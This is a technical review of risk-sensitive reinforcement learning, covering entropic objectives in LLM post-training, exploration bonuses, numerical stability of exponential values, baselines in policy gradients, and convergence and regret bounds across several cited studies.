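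A model trained with a risk-seeking objective can still do worse than the original model when both get many attempts at each problem. This happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, although the risk-seeking versions still did better than the risk-neutral ones. Jiang and colleagues speculate that the best policy was too far from the starting one.

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, but Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related method. At pass@64, their smaller base model solved 33.8% of problems, compared with 32.6% after GRPO training and 37.7% after MaxRL training. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also replace the average reward with a risk-based objective in *RiskPO*. They argue that training on the average overemphasizes answers the model is already likely to give and neglects rare but informative lines of reasoning.

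Favoring hard questions can also reduce single-answer accuracy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs an example with an easy question, which the model gets right 86% of the time, and a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. Improving on one makes the model worse at the other. A step that increases pass@10 lowers pass@1, because pass@10 gives the hard question nearly 20 million times the weight of the easy one. The entropic objective with β = 2 would give it only four times the weight. This smaller ratio may be why Jiang and colleagues saw little or no loss at pass@1.

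### More variety, but not among correct answers

Jiang and colleagues report that their risk-seeking models gave more distinct final answers than the neutral ones, and interpret this as greater diversity of reasoning. But a competition problem normally has one correct final answer, so the additional answers must be wrong. The measure doesn't show whether the models found more ways to reach the right answer. The spread of the policy was lowest at β = 0 but didn't increase steadily with β.

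In theory, the exponential shouldn't affect variety among correct answers. Once every answer is correct, the value of the usual objective doesn't depend on how varied the answers are, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also shows. For models that still make mistakes, *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage has zero covariance with a measure of diversity among the correct answers. The same holds for the risk-sensitive advantage at every β, because it also has one value for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones.

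Gradient training can still reduce the variety of correct solutions. Suppose a softmax policy gives one correct solution a probability of 0.3, another 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. Both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.6. A gradient step raises each one's score by its advantage times its probability, so the scores rise by 0.18 and 0.06, and the more common solution pulls further ahead. At β = 4 the rises are 0.107 and 0.036, still a ratio of three to one. On a single question with exact gradients, the model therefore goes through the same sequence of policies whatever the value of β, and ends with the same mix of correct solutions. Any difference in variety must come from interaction between questions, from sampling, or from stopping at different points in that sequence.

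### How a cautious agent can explore

If a cautious objective doesn't tell an agent which actions to try, the designer can add a separate rule for collecting data. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in another paper titled *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use optimism in the face of uncertainty as this rule. The agent first assumes that every untried action leads to the highest possible return, and gives up that assumption only as evidence comes in.

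For each action, one risk-sensitive algorithm keeps an average of exp(βR), where R is the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. It also calculates a bonus that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has tried the action. The algorithm adds the bonus to the average if β is positive and subtracts it if β is negative, because exp(βR) then decreases as R increases. In both cases, the bonus raises the action's estimated value once the algorithm takes the logarithm and divides by β.

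A cautious agent with β = −4 can choose between a safe action worth exactly 0.5 and a risky action that pays 1 about 76% of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky action's average of exp(−4R) is 0.25, which gives it an entropic value of 0.35, so the agent should end up choosing the safe action. Suppose the observed average stays at 0.25 and the algorithm subtracts a bonus of 0.29/√N from it, where N is the number of tries. After four tries, the optimistic value of the risky action is −¼ · log(0.25 − 0.145) = 0.56, so the agent tries it again. After seven tries, the value drops below 0.5 and the agent switches to the safe action. If the algorithm added the bonus instead, the value after four tries would be 0.23, and the agent would avoid the risky action because it had little data on it.

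The bonus grows as the agent becomes more risk-averse or more risk-seeking. Measured in units of value, it is proportional to (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|, where H is the episode length and each reward lies between 0 and 1. At H = 10 and β = −0.5, the bonus is 29 times its risk-neutral size. A very cautious agent therefore needs to explore more than a risk-neutral one under this algorithm. Its objective depends heavily on rare bad outcomes, and a few ordinary episodes provide little information about them.

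The original exploration bonus was larger than necessary. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier algorithm used the same multiplier, |exp(βH) − 1|, at every step, although less reward remains to be collected as the episode goes on. Their version replaces H, the episode length, with the number of steps left. With H = 10 and β = 0.5, the old multiplier at the last step is 227 times the new one. The smaller bonus, together with a better analysis, removes an exponential factor from the regret bound.

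Researchers have applied the same separation to other cautious objectives. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses optimism to learn policies with a high CVaR, the average return over the worst episodes. During learning, the method shifts some estimated probability from the worst returns to the best ones, so that the agent tries actions it would otherwise reject too early.

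An agent that explores this way may take serious risks during training to learn a policy that avoids them. In the two-state task with the trap, a cautious agent should never take the risky action. An optimistic learner that tried it once in each of 100 episodes would have a 63% chance of falling into the trap at least once. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a designer training a physical robot would also have to limit what the robot can try.

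## Gradient variance, hidden baselines and numerical failure

Even an agent that tries every action learns from a limited number of random episodes. Exponential weights make a few of those episodes count far more than the rest, so a large batch can provide little more information than a small one.

### How many episodes count

The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an equally precise average. For weights w, it equals (Σw)²/Σw². The robot's five deliveries had returns of 4, 11, 12, 13 and 15. With weights exp(βR), they count as 2.5 episodes at β = 0.5 but only 1.1 at β = −0.5, because the delivery with a return of 4 then has 94% of the total weight.

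In a large batch of N episodes, the effective sample size is close to N · E[w]²/E[w²]. If the returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(βR)] = exp(βμ + β²σ²/2). Substituting this into both averages gives

N · exp(2βμ + β²σ²) / exp(2βμ + 2β²σ²) = N · exp(−β²σ²).

The mean cancels, and the sign of β makes no difference.

| \|β\|σ | Effective size of a batch of 1,000 | Share of episodes with half the total weight | Episodes needed, relative to β = 0 |
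|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 779 | 31% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 368 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 2.3% | 13 |
| 3 | below 1 | 0.13% | 900 |

The last column compares the variance of the risk-sensitive advantage, (exp(β²σ²) − 1)/β², with the ordinary variance σ². The comparison is for an action that shifts the mean return slightly without changing its spread, since the expected gradient is then the same for every β and only the noise differs.

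At |β|σ = 3 the formula gives an effective size of 0.1, but the effective size of a real batch is at least 1. Half the weight should come from about one episode in 740, but a batch of 1,000 often contains at most one such episode.

This problem does not arise when the model trains on a single question with right-or-wrong rewards. Each advantage is then the ordinary one multiplied by w(p), so the signal and the noise scale by the same factor.

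### Why the logarithm hides risk

Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of a sample average is biased downward. After division by β, the estimate is still biased downward for a risk-seeking agent (β > 0) but upward for a risk-averse one (β < 0), so a risk-averse agent tends to underestimate risk.

In the two-state task with the trap, taking the risk once has a value of −47.59 at β = −0.1. If the agent estimates this value from a batch of 50 attempts, there is a 61% chance that it never falls into the trap and its estimate is +1. If it falls exactly once, the estimate is −53.8. The average estimate over all possible batches is about −21.

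More data may not help much when the agent is very cautious. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) gives an example in which losses average 2.4 but the true entropic value, by the paper's formula, is about −8 for β = −4. No sample can produce an estimate worse than its largest loss, and only about one loss in two million exceeds 8, so a sample of several thousand will almost certainly give too favorable a value. The paper proposes correcting the bias by fitting a distribution to the data and resampling from it. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit didn't correct the bias enough, so the proposed methods fit the tail more carefully.

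The bias is worst in TD learning, where each update normally uses a single next state. Learning the exponential value itself,

Z(s, a) = E[exp(βR) | s, a],

removes it. Without discounting, this value satisfies Z(s, a) = E[exp(βr) · Z(s′, a′)], where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. There is no logarithm outside the average, so one observed transition gives an unbiased target if the next value is correct. The price is that Z can be astronomically large or small.

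### Exponential values on CartPole

Granados and Pacheco demonstrated the problem on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, so with their discount factor of 0.99 the return can approach 100. The table shows the values a network would have to learn.

| β | exp(βR) for a return of 20 | exp(βR) for a return of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
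| 0.1 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| −0.1 | 0.135 | 0.000045 |
| −1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The largest value in the table exceeds the limit of 32-bit floating-point numbers, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At β = −0.1, the values for good states are so small that a network with an error of 0.001 can't distinguish a return of 70 from one of 100. A network that outputs zero for all of these states has almost no error to correct.

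Granados and Pacheco trained networks with these four values of β for 200,000 steps. For both negative values, the outputs and gradients were close to zero. For both positive values, they were orders of magnitude larger than those of DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, and the gradients exploded. Only one of the four agents learned an optimal policy. Every β has essentially the same optimum in this task, so attitude to risk can't explain why the other three agents failed to learn it.

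A table of values can fail in the same way. In a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, each move earned a reward of −1 and a fall earned −10. At β = −10 the values exploded, and after 50,000 episodes the agent still couldn't reach its destination. The sign of βR determines whether values vanish or explode, so negative β made them vanish on CartPole, where rewards are positive, but explode in the grid, where rewards are negative.

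### Working with the logarithm of the value

To remedy this, Granados and Pacheco first have the network output Q, the logarithm of Z, instead of Z. The entropic value is then Q/β. At β = 1, the network represents an entropic value of 100 by outputting 100 instead of about 10⁴³.

The training target is still exp(y), where y is βr plus the network's output for the next state. The gradient of the squared error therefore still contains large exponentials:

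exp(Q) · (exp(Q) − exp(y)) · ∇Q.

Granados and Pacheco rewrite it as exp(m) · f · ∇Q, where m = Q + max(Q, y) and f always lies between −1 and 1. Only exp(m) can now overflow or vanish. They subtract the largest m in each batch from every m in that batch if β is positive, or the smallest if β is negative. They then clip the result to a fixed range (−5 to 5 in their robot experiments). With that range, the factor that replaces exp(m) lies between 0.007 and 1 for positive β, or between 1 and 148 for negative β.

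With these changes, all four settings learned optimal policies on CartPole. The learned Q/β values were also close to DQN's, as they should be, since CartPole's rewards and transitions are deterministic.

However, clipping limits the weight of the rare outcomes that the exponential is supposed to emphasize. Suppose an action usually gives a reward of 0 but has a 1% chance of giving −100. Its entropic value at β = −0.1 is −54.0, and the clipped update settles at that value if every sample in the batch comes from this action. If the chance is 0.1%, the correct value is −31.4, but the clipped update settles at about −1.6. At that estimate, the update gives the −100 reward only 148 times the weight of a 0 reward, while the correct ratio is almost 19,000. An agent trained this way could learn stably and still be much less cautious than its β implies.

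Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not stabilize learning in every setting and that β still needs tuning.

### Results on simulated robots

Their full algorithm, rsEAC, also trains a policy network that outputs one action for each state. It updates this network using the gradient of Q/β with respect to the action, a gradient that contains no exponential. They tested the algorithm in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on tasks with a region where the reward is noisy. The noise averages to zero, so it gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to avoid the region.

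Over five runs on a pendulum task with a noisy region, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1, rsEAC entered the region with β = 1 and avoided it with β = −1, earning high returns in both cases. R-AC, the actor-critic algorithm of Noorani and colleagues, earned low returns and showed no clear attitude to risk.

Three harder tasks used simulated robots that could move left or right. When noise is normally distributed, a cautious agent treats each noisy step as a guaranteed loss of |β|σ²/2. The table gives this loss for the three values of β that Granados and Pacheco tried with rsEAC.

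| Robot | Noisy region | Standard deviation of noise | Loss per step, β = −0.0025 | Loss per step, β = −0.01 | Loss per step, β = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Position above 0.5 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Position below −3 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ant | Position above 0.5 | 7 | 0.061 | 0.245 | 1.23 |

Each algorithm trained for ten runs of a million steps each. The learning curves show that rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions and outperformed R-AC on all three robots. Its final performance was similar to that of MVPI, which penalizes the variance of rewards, except on Ant, where rsEAC did better.

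At this level of noise, an agent has to learn from individual steps rather than whole episodes. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps in HalfCheetah's noisy region, the noise in the return has a standard deviation σ of 316. At β = −0.01, |β|σ is 3.2, and a million episodes weighted by exp(βR) would have an effective sample size of about 45. For the noise in a single step, |β|σ is only 0.1.

The comparison with R-AC was not entirely even, because Granados and Pacheco chose R-AC's β from −1, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.01, which excluded the mildest setting available to rsEAC. In their main CartPole tests of R-AC, Noorani and colleagues had used much smaller values, −0.001 and 0.005. At those values βR stays within about 0.5 of zero, where the exponential is nearly a straight line, so their success with R-AC is compatible with its failure at β = ±1.

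An earlier method, from *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025), avoids exponential values. It trains a model of the environment and then a distorted copy of it, which is pessimistic for a cautious agent and optimistic for a bold one. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. For noise with a standard deviation of 10 and β = −0.01, the best pessimistic copy lowers the average reward by 1 and the penalty term adds back 0.5, leaving a net loss of 0.5 per step, which is exactly the entropic value. In tests on similar robot tasks, this method earned higher returns than R-AC. But the agent has to learn an accurate model, and for negative β, the training steps aren't guaranteed to improve the entropic objective each time.

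### Does the exponential supply its own baseline?

The simplest risk-sensitive policy gradient has no value network. It weights each sampled action by exp(βR)/β, where R is the return from that action onward. Noorani and colleagues argue that this weight contains a "natural baseline" that reduces variance and speeds up learning. Their argument starts from the expansion

exp(βR)/β = 1/β + R + βR²/2 + β²R³/6 + …

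They compare this with the usual weight, R − b, and call everything other than R the baseline:

b = −(1/β + βR²/2 + β²R³/6 + …).

A true baseline can't depend on the sampled action, but this b does, through R. The terms in R² and higher powers change the expected gradient and make the objective sensitive to risk. Only the constant term 1/β acts as a true baseline, with b = −1/β.

That constant is a poor baseline because it is unrelated to the returns, while a useful baseline is usually near the typical return. Its magnitude also grows without limit as β approaches zero. At β = 0.001, the robot's five deliveries have weights between 1,004 and 1,015. If each action has little influence on the return, the variance of the updates is about 73,000 times what it would be with ordinary returns and their mean as the baseline. As β approaches zero, the expected gradient approaches that of REINFORCE,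 but the variance of the individual updates grows without limit.

Since exp(βR) is always positive, the weight always has the same sign as β.

| Return | Weight, β = −0.1 | Weight, β = 0 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −220,265 | −100 | 0.0005 |
| −50 | −1,484 | −50 | 0.07 |
| 10 | −3.7 | 10 | 27 |
| 100 | −0.0005 | 100 | 220,265 |

Every update makes the sampled action more likely if β is positive and less likely if β is negative, however good or bad the episode was. The direction of a single update therefore doesn't indicate whether the action was good, but the agent can still learn because its updates are larger for some actions than for others.

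Noorani and colleagues support their claim with experiments on Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link pendulum and loses a point for each step it takes. REINFORCE without a baseline failed to solve the task. REINFORCE with a baseline solved it, as did the risk-sensitive versions with β = −0.1 and β = 0.1. All three had similar average returns, but the risk-sensitive versions did better in their worst runs.

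The constant 1/β can't explain why both risk-sensitive versions succeeded, because it is +10 in one and −10 in the other. The table suggests that a sharper contrast between good and bad episodes could have helped both versions learn, even without a baseline. A discounted return of −100 corresponds to a failed episode and −50 to a fairly quick success. Plain REINFORCE gives the failure twice the weight of the success. The exponential makes the ratio 148 to 1, in favor of the failure when β = −0.1 and the success when β = 0.1. On CartPole, adding a baseline to REINFORCE made no significant difference, so those results can't show that the exponential helps by supplying one.

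The risk-sensitive advantage of Jiang and colleagues includes a genuine baseline, E[exp(βR)]/β, and R-AC subtracts a learned estimate of it. However, the printed R-AC update divides by |β| instead of β. For negative β, this would make actions more likely when their returns are worse than expected, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the algorithm.

### Baselines with equal variance

Researchers usually justify baselines as a way to reduce variance, but a baseline also determines which sampled actions become more likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated these effects. The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline, with a minimum at b*, so for any given policy the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε give the same variance as well as the same expected gradient.

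Chung and colleagues compared such pairs on a bandit whose three arms gave fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the best arm 0.6% of the time and the worst arm 88% of the time. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides the change in a sampled arm's score by the arm's probability, so a rarely chosen arm gets a large update. With ε = 0.5, all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best arm, while some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled permanently on the 0.7 arm.

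A low baseline makes most sampled actions look better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes the agent move away from what it has just tried, so it keeps sampling alternatives but may converge slowly.

Their example with two arms, paying 1 and 0, shows how an agent gets stuck. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless arm has a positive weight of 0 − (−1) = 1, so each time the agent picks it, the agent becomes more likely to pick it again. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% of the agents settled on the worthless arm, with the highest percentage at the largest learning rate. For an agent that starts with a 27% chance of picking the good arm and uses a learning rate of 0.5, their formula gives at least a 38% chance that it never picks the good arm.

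Chung and colleagues also prove that the minimum-variance baseline can lead the agent to the wrong arm in the three-armed bandit, while an agent using a baseline with higher variance finds the best arm with probability one. The better baseline lies between the two highest rewards, for example at 0.8. Every update then favors the best arm, because picking it raises its probability and picking either of the others lowers the probability of the arm picked.

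Tests in a grid of four rooms gave similar results. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 lay in the rooms next to the start, and a goal worth 1 lay in the farthest room. When the baseline was 1 less than the minimum-variance value, agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal. Higher baselines produced higher returns and more varied policies, but the agents didn't fully converge to the best policy.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains how a value baseline keeps an agent from getting permanently stuck on an inferior action. Suppose an agent happens to keep picking the same inferior action. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, its probability of picking anything else shrinks exponentially. The sum of those probabilities is finite, so the agent may never try another action. With the policy's average reward as the baseline, the advantage of the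 repeated action shrinks as that action becomes more likely. The probability of trying something else then falls no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Because the sum of 1/t is infinite, the agent eventually tries the alternatives.

The variance of the natural policy gradient is unbounded with both methods, so lower variance can't explain why one converges and the other may not. Convergence can still take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95, while individual rewards ranged from −2.03 to 3.97. An agent that started with an 88% chance of picking the second-best action took about 8 million updates to move away from it.

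The risk parameter can have a similar effect. In the earlier bandit with arms paying 1, 0.6 and 0, the 0.6 arm had a positive advantage at β = −4 and a negative one at β = 8. After sampling that arm, the cautious agent therefore commits to it, while the bold agent moves away from it, as an agent does with the better baseline of Chung and colleagues.

If the programmer leaves out the baseline, both directions reverse. The 0.6 arm has a weight of −0.02 at β = −4 and 15.2 at β = 8, so the cautious agent moves away from it and the bold agent commits to it. The versions with and without the baseline have the same optimum and, up to a positive scale factor, the same expected gradient. If an experiment finds that caution changes how willing agents are to try alternatives, the cause may therefore be a missing baseline.

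## Whether risk-sensitive agents converge faster or slower

Two studies of how fast risk-sensitive agents learn used different measures of speed and different kinds of task, and their results seem to conflict. Fei and colleagues proved in 2020 that regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy during learning, can grow exponentially with |β|, whether β is positive or negative. *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) argues that a risk-averse agent can converge in fewer updates than a neutral one, and reports experiments in which it did.

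### Four measures of speed

Iteration complexity is the number of updates an algorithm needs before the gradient of its objective becomes shorter than a threshold ε. A short gradient means only that small changes to the policy barely affect the objective, which is true of the best policy but can also be true of a very bad one. Some papers prove the stronger result that the algorithm converges to a globally optimal policy. Yu and Ying (2023) prove this for policy gradients under one class of risk measures in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Policy Gradient Methods*.

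Regret is the total value an agent loses by not following the best policy while it learns. If the best policy has an entropic value of 12, and the agent's policies in its first three episodes have values of 7, 10 and 12, its regret over those episodes is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7.

Value error is the gap between the values an agent has learned and the true ones. It can shrink while regret keeps growing, because an agent can learn accurate values from random behavior.

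Learning curves usually show an agent's mean return after a given number of episodes, but a risk-averse agent doesn't maximize mean return. In the two-state task with the trap, a risk-averse agent that had learned its objective perfectly would have an expected return of 0, compared with 0.917 for a risk-neutral agent, so on a plot of mean returns it would appear never to have learned.

### One threshold, different standards

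The same gradient threshold can be strict for one objective and lenient for another. For a single right-or-wrong question and a policy with one adjustable number, as in the earlier calculation of learning times, the gradient of the exponential utility is c · p(1 − p), where p is the success rate and c = (exp(β) − 1)/β. If agents with different values of β all start at a success rate of 0.3, and each agent's learning rate is set to cancel c, their learning curves are identical. Yet with a threshold of ε = 0.05, they "converge" at very different times.

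| β | Success rate when the gradient reaches 0.05 | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.715 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 0.947 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 281 |

The cautious agent meets the threshold first because its gradient is small everywhere. If training had started at a success rate of 0.1, it would have met the threshold before its first update.

Papers also define the threshold differently. Liu and colleagues require the length of the gradient to be at most ε, while *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) sets this limit on the squared length. Under the second definition, the neutral agent in the table would converge at a success rate of 0.66. Both papers report a complexity of order 1/ε², but 1/ε² for the squared length is equivalent to 1/ε⁴ for the length itself.

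### The exponential cost in the worst case

Fei and colleagues measured regret on the scale of the entropic risk objective. If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, every policy has an entropic value between 0 and H, whatever β is. The regret over K episodes therefore can't exceed KH, so an exponential factor in the regret can't be explained by the objective itself taking exponentially large values.

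They analyzed two algorithms. RSVI recalculates its value estimates from all stored experience before each episode, and RSQ updates them as experience arrives. For S states, A actions and T steps in total, the regret of RSVI is at most of order

λ(|β|H²) · √(H³S²AT), with λ(u) = (exp(3u) − 1)/u,

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound for RSQ has the same λ, multiplied by √(H⁴SAT). Both grow as √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero for every β. The factor λ, however, grows enormously. With episodes of 10 steps, it is 3 for a neutral agent, 19 for |β| = 0.01 and about 10¹² for |β| = 0.1. In the last case, the bound for RSVI becomes lower than the obvious limit of KH only after about 10²⁷ steps.

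Much of that factor came from the method of proof. For positive β, an error of Δ in the next state's value V can change exp(βV) by up to about β · exp(βH) · Δ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns this back into an error in value, which can now be exp(βH) times as large as Δ. A proof that makes this conversion at each of H steps ends up with a factor of exp(βH²). In their 2021 paper, Fei and colleagues instead worked with what they call the exponential Bellman equation,

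exp(βQ(s, a)) = E[exp(βr) · exp(βV(s′))],

where Q(s, a) is the entropic value of taking action a in state s. An error in exp(βV) now grows by at most a factor of exp(β) per step, or exp(βH) over the whole episode. With H = 10 and β = 0.1, this reduces the factor from 22,026 to 2.7.

Fei and colleagues prove that the remaining exponential factor in |β| and H is unavoidable in some tasks for any algorithm whose regret grows as √T. A choice between two actions, in episodes of 20 steps with β = −0.5, shows why. The safe action always returns 19.3. The other action returns 20, except that in some worlds it has a 1 in 22,026 chance of returning 0. Its entropic value is 20 if a return of 0 is impossible and 18.6 if it is possible.

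The cautious agent must work out whether its world is dangerous or harmless, but even in a dangerous world there is an 80% chance of seeing no disaster in 5,000 tries of the second action. It loses 0.7 per episode if it keeps trying that action in a dangerous world, and 0.7 in every later episode if it gives the action up in a harmless one. A neutral agent doesn't have this problem, because the second action has a mean return of at least 19.999 in both worlds. With 40-step episodes, the same construction gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 485 million.

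A risk-seeking agent with β = 0.5 has the same problem with rare high returns. It values an action that always returns 0 at 0, but a 1 in 22,026 chance of returning 20 instead raises that value to 1.4. To choose correctly between this action and a certain return of 0.7, the agent has to find out whether the return of 20 is possible.

Risk-sensitive agents can need many samples even when every state is easy to reach, because they still have to wait for rare outcomes. Mortensen and Talebi (2025) assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action on request. For the recursive entropic objective, they prove upper and lower bounds on the number of samples that grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ), for both signs of β.

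The need to explore can slow learning further under other risk measures. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that apply CVaR at every step, so the worst fraction α of next states determines each value. In its hardest example, a reliable learner needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/α^(H−1), where H is the number of steps per episode, because the states that matter are hard to reach. At α = 10% and H = 5, this factor is 10,000.

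### Rates for discounted tasks

Naskar and colleagues bounded how fast the value error shrinks in Thoppe and colleagues' two algorithms for learning the recursive objective. After n updates, the expected error is at most a constant divided by √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes about four times as many updates. The constant changes with the degree of risk aversion, but the rate does not.

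Thoppe and colleagues had proved narrower results. Their rate for the algorithm that keeps the logarithm assumed independently drawn states and actions, and their rate for the simpler algorithm covered only a task with a single value to learn. Naskar and colleagues allow the agent to learn from one continuous stream of experience, but they assume a finite table of values and a fixed data-collecting policy that keeps trying every action in every state. One version of the simpler algorithm averages its estimates over time, so step sizes can be chosen without knowing the task, but its proof also requires every state to have a single best action. Because the data-collecting policy already tries every action in every state, none of these results measures how difficult exploration is.

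For the simpler algorithm, the constant in the error bound is at least as large as

exp(2|β|R_max / (γ(1 − γ))),

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. If rewards have a size of at most 1, this number is only 9.2 at γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1. In the two-state task, however, the trap gives −10 at each step, and the number rises to 4.5 billion. Because the error shrinks only as 1/√n, the theorem can't guarantee an error below 100% until after about 2 × 10¹⁹ updates.

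In practice, agents can learn far faster than this. In the cliff experiment by Naskar and colleagues, with β = −10 and a penalty of 30 for a fall, the same number has about 2,900 digits, yet both algorithms learned to prefer safer routes within 500 episodes of at most 1,000 steps each.

The theorem for the simpler algorithm also bounds the relative error in the exponential value, not the error in units of reward. With γ = 0.9, overestimating the exponential value by 10% corresponds to an error of 0.86 in reward at β = −0.1, but 858 at β = −0.0001. All values in the cliff task lie within 300 of zero, so a 10% error at β = −0.0001 would make the estimate useless. The bound for the other algorithm is in units of reward, so it doesn't have this problem.

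### The argument that caution reduces the number of updates

Liu and colleagues studied REINFORCE with exponential weights. They started from a general theorem about gradient methods, which guarantees a gradient of length at most ε after

n = (12δ₀L/ε²) · max{B, 12δ₀A/ε², 2C/ε²}

updates. Here δ₀ is the gap between the starting policy's objective and the best possible one, and A, B and C limit the size of the sampled gradients. The smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change. A smaller L allows larger steps and gives a smaller n. If the agent knows the exact gradient, A and C are zero and n grows as 1/ε², the rate that Liu and colleagues report. With noisy gradients, which their experiments use, the formula grows as 1/ε⁴.

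They then derive a smoothness constant for the risk-sensitive agent that equals the neutral agent's L multiplied by

exp(u)/u, where u = |β| × the sum of the discounted absolute rewards.

The minimum of this ratio is e, or about 2.72, at u = 1, so the risk-sensitive agent has the larger bound for every value of β. Liu and colleagues mistakenly calculate the minimum as β²e, and conclude that suitable values of |β| lie between (1 − γ)/r_max and 0.61, where r_max is the largest reward.

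In their April 2025 version, Liu and colleagues list the impossible inequality as Assumption 3. The August 2025 revision drops that label but doesn't repair the proof, because it keeps the inequality and its main theorem still requires the ratio to be below 1. With the correct ratio, their formula gives the risk-sensitive agent a bound at least 2.7 times as large. That isn't evidence that the agent learns more slowly, because the formula gives only an upper limit for each agent.

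When rewards are positive, a corrected calculation could give a cautious agent a smaller smoothness constant, because the weight exp(βR)/β never exceeds 1/|β| in size. At β = −0.1 that limit is 10, whereas the neutral agent's weights can reach 87 on CartPole with episodes of up to 200 steps and γ = 0.99. But the comparison would again hold the two agents to unequal standards, because the cautious agent's whole objective has a smaller scale.

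The starting gap δ₀ shows how different the scales are. If an untrained controller balances the pole for 20 steps and a perfect one for 200, δ₀ is about 68 for the neutral agent, 1.6 for β = −0.1 and 57,600 for β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues use the same symbols δ₀, A, B, C and ε for the neutral and risk-sensitive agents, as if these numbers were equal. Dividing all of a neutral agent's rewards by ten would shrink both L and δ₀ by a factor of ten, so with exact gradients the bound would fall by a factor of 100, even though the task would be no easier.

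### The experiments

Liu and colleagues also compared risk-neutral and risk-averse agents on three tasks. In all of them, the agents sampled 10 episodes per update, used a discount factor of 0.99 and trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Task | Training episodes | Values of β | Result compared with the neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2,000 | −0.01, −0.1, −1, −10 | Steadier at −0.01; faster, with higher returns, at −0.1 |
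| Robot navigation | 10,000 | −0.5, −1, −5 | Faster and steadier, with higher returns, at −0.5 and −1; learning less efficient at −5 |
| MiniGrid, a 6 × 6 grid | 8,000 | −0.1, −0.5, −10 | Little faster but steadier at −0.1 and −0.5; oscillating at −10 |

The CartPole and navigation results come from ten runs for each agent. On MiniGrid, the gradient shrank faster for the agents with β = −0.1 and −0.5 than for the neutral agent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as faster convergence, but they saw no pronounced acceleration in the learning curves.

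They suggest that a cautious agent may learn faster because it has fewer catastrophes to recover from. These tasks offer little chance to test that. In CartPole and MiniGrid, only the starting position and the agent's own choice of actions are random. The description of the navigation task doesn't include any random motion either. Its reward depends only on the distance to the goal, so hitting the obstacle can lower the return only indirectly, for example by ending the episode.

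In two of the tasks, the smaller values of β also make the objective only slightly nonlinear. Reaching the goal in MiniGrid normally earns at most 1, so at β = −0.1 every weight lies between −10 and −9.05, and the expected gradient is within about 10% of the risk-neutral one. In the navigation task, a robot that stays at a distance of 1 from the goal earns 0.0049 per step, or less than 0.5 in total after discounting, so at β = −0.5, βR is only about −0.25. Any large difference in learning between these agents and the risk-neutral one is therefore unlikely to come from their risk sensitivity.

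### Caution as a shorter horizon

CartPole is different, because returns there are large enough for β = −0.1 to change the weights substantially. The change has a simple interpretation that doesn't involve risk. Suppose the pole falls m steps after some action. Every step earns 1, so without discounting the return from that action onward is m, and its weight at β = −0.1 is

exp(−0.1m)/(−0.1) = −10 × 0.905^m.

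An ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.905 gets a return of (1 − 0.905^m)/(1 − 0.905) from the same action. Subtracting a constant baseline of 1/(1 − 0.905) leaves a weight of about −10.5 × 0.905^m. The two agents' weights therefore differ only in scale, by about 5%, and Adam cancels that difference.

On this task, a risk-averse agent is therefore equivalent to a risk-neutral one with a constant baseline and a discount factor of exp(β), which shortens its horizon.

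| β | Equivalent discount factor | Approximate horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.990 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.905 | 10.5 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 1.6 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1 |

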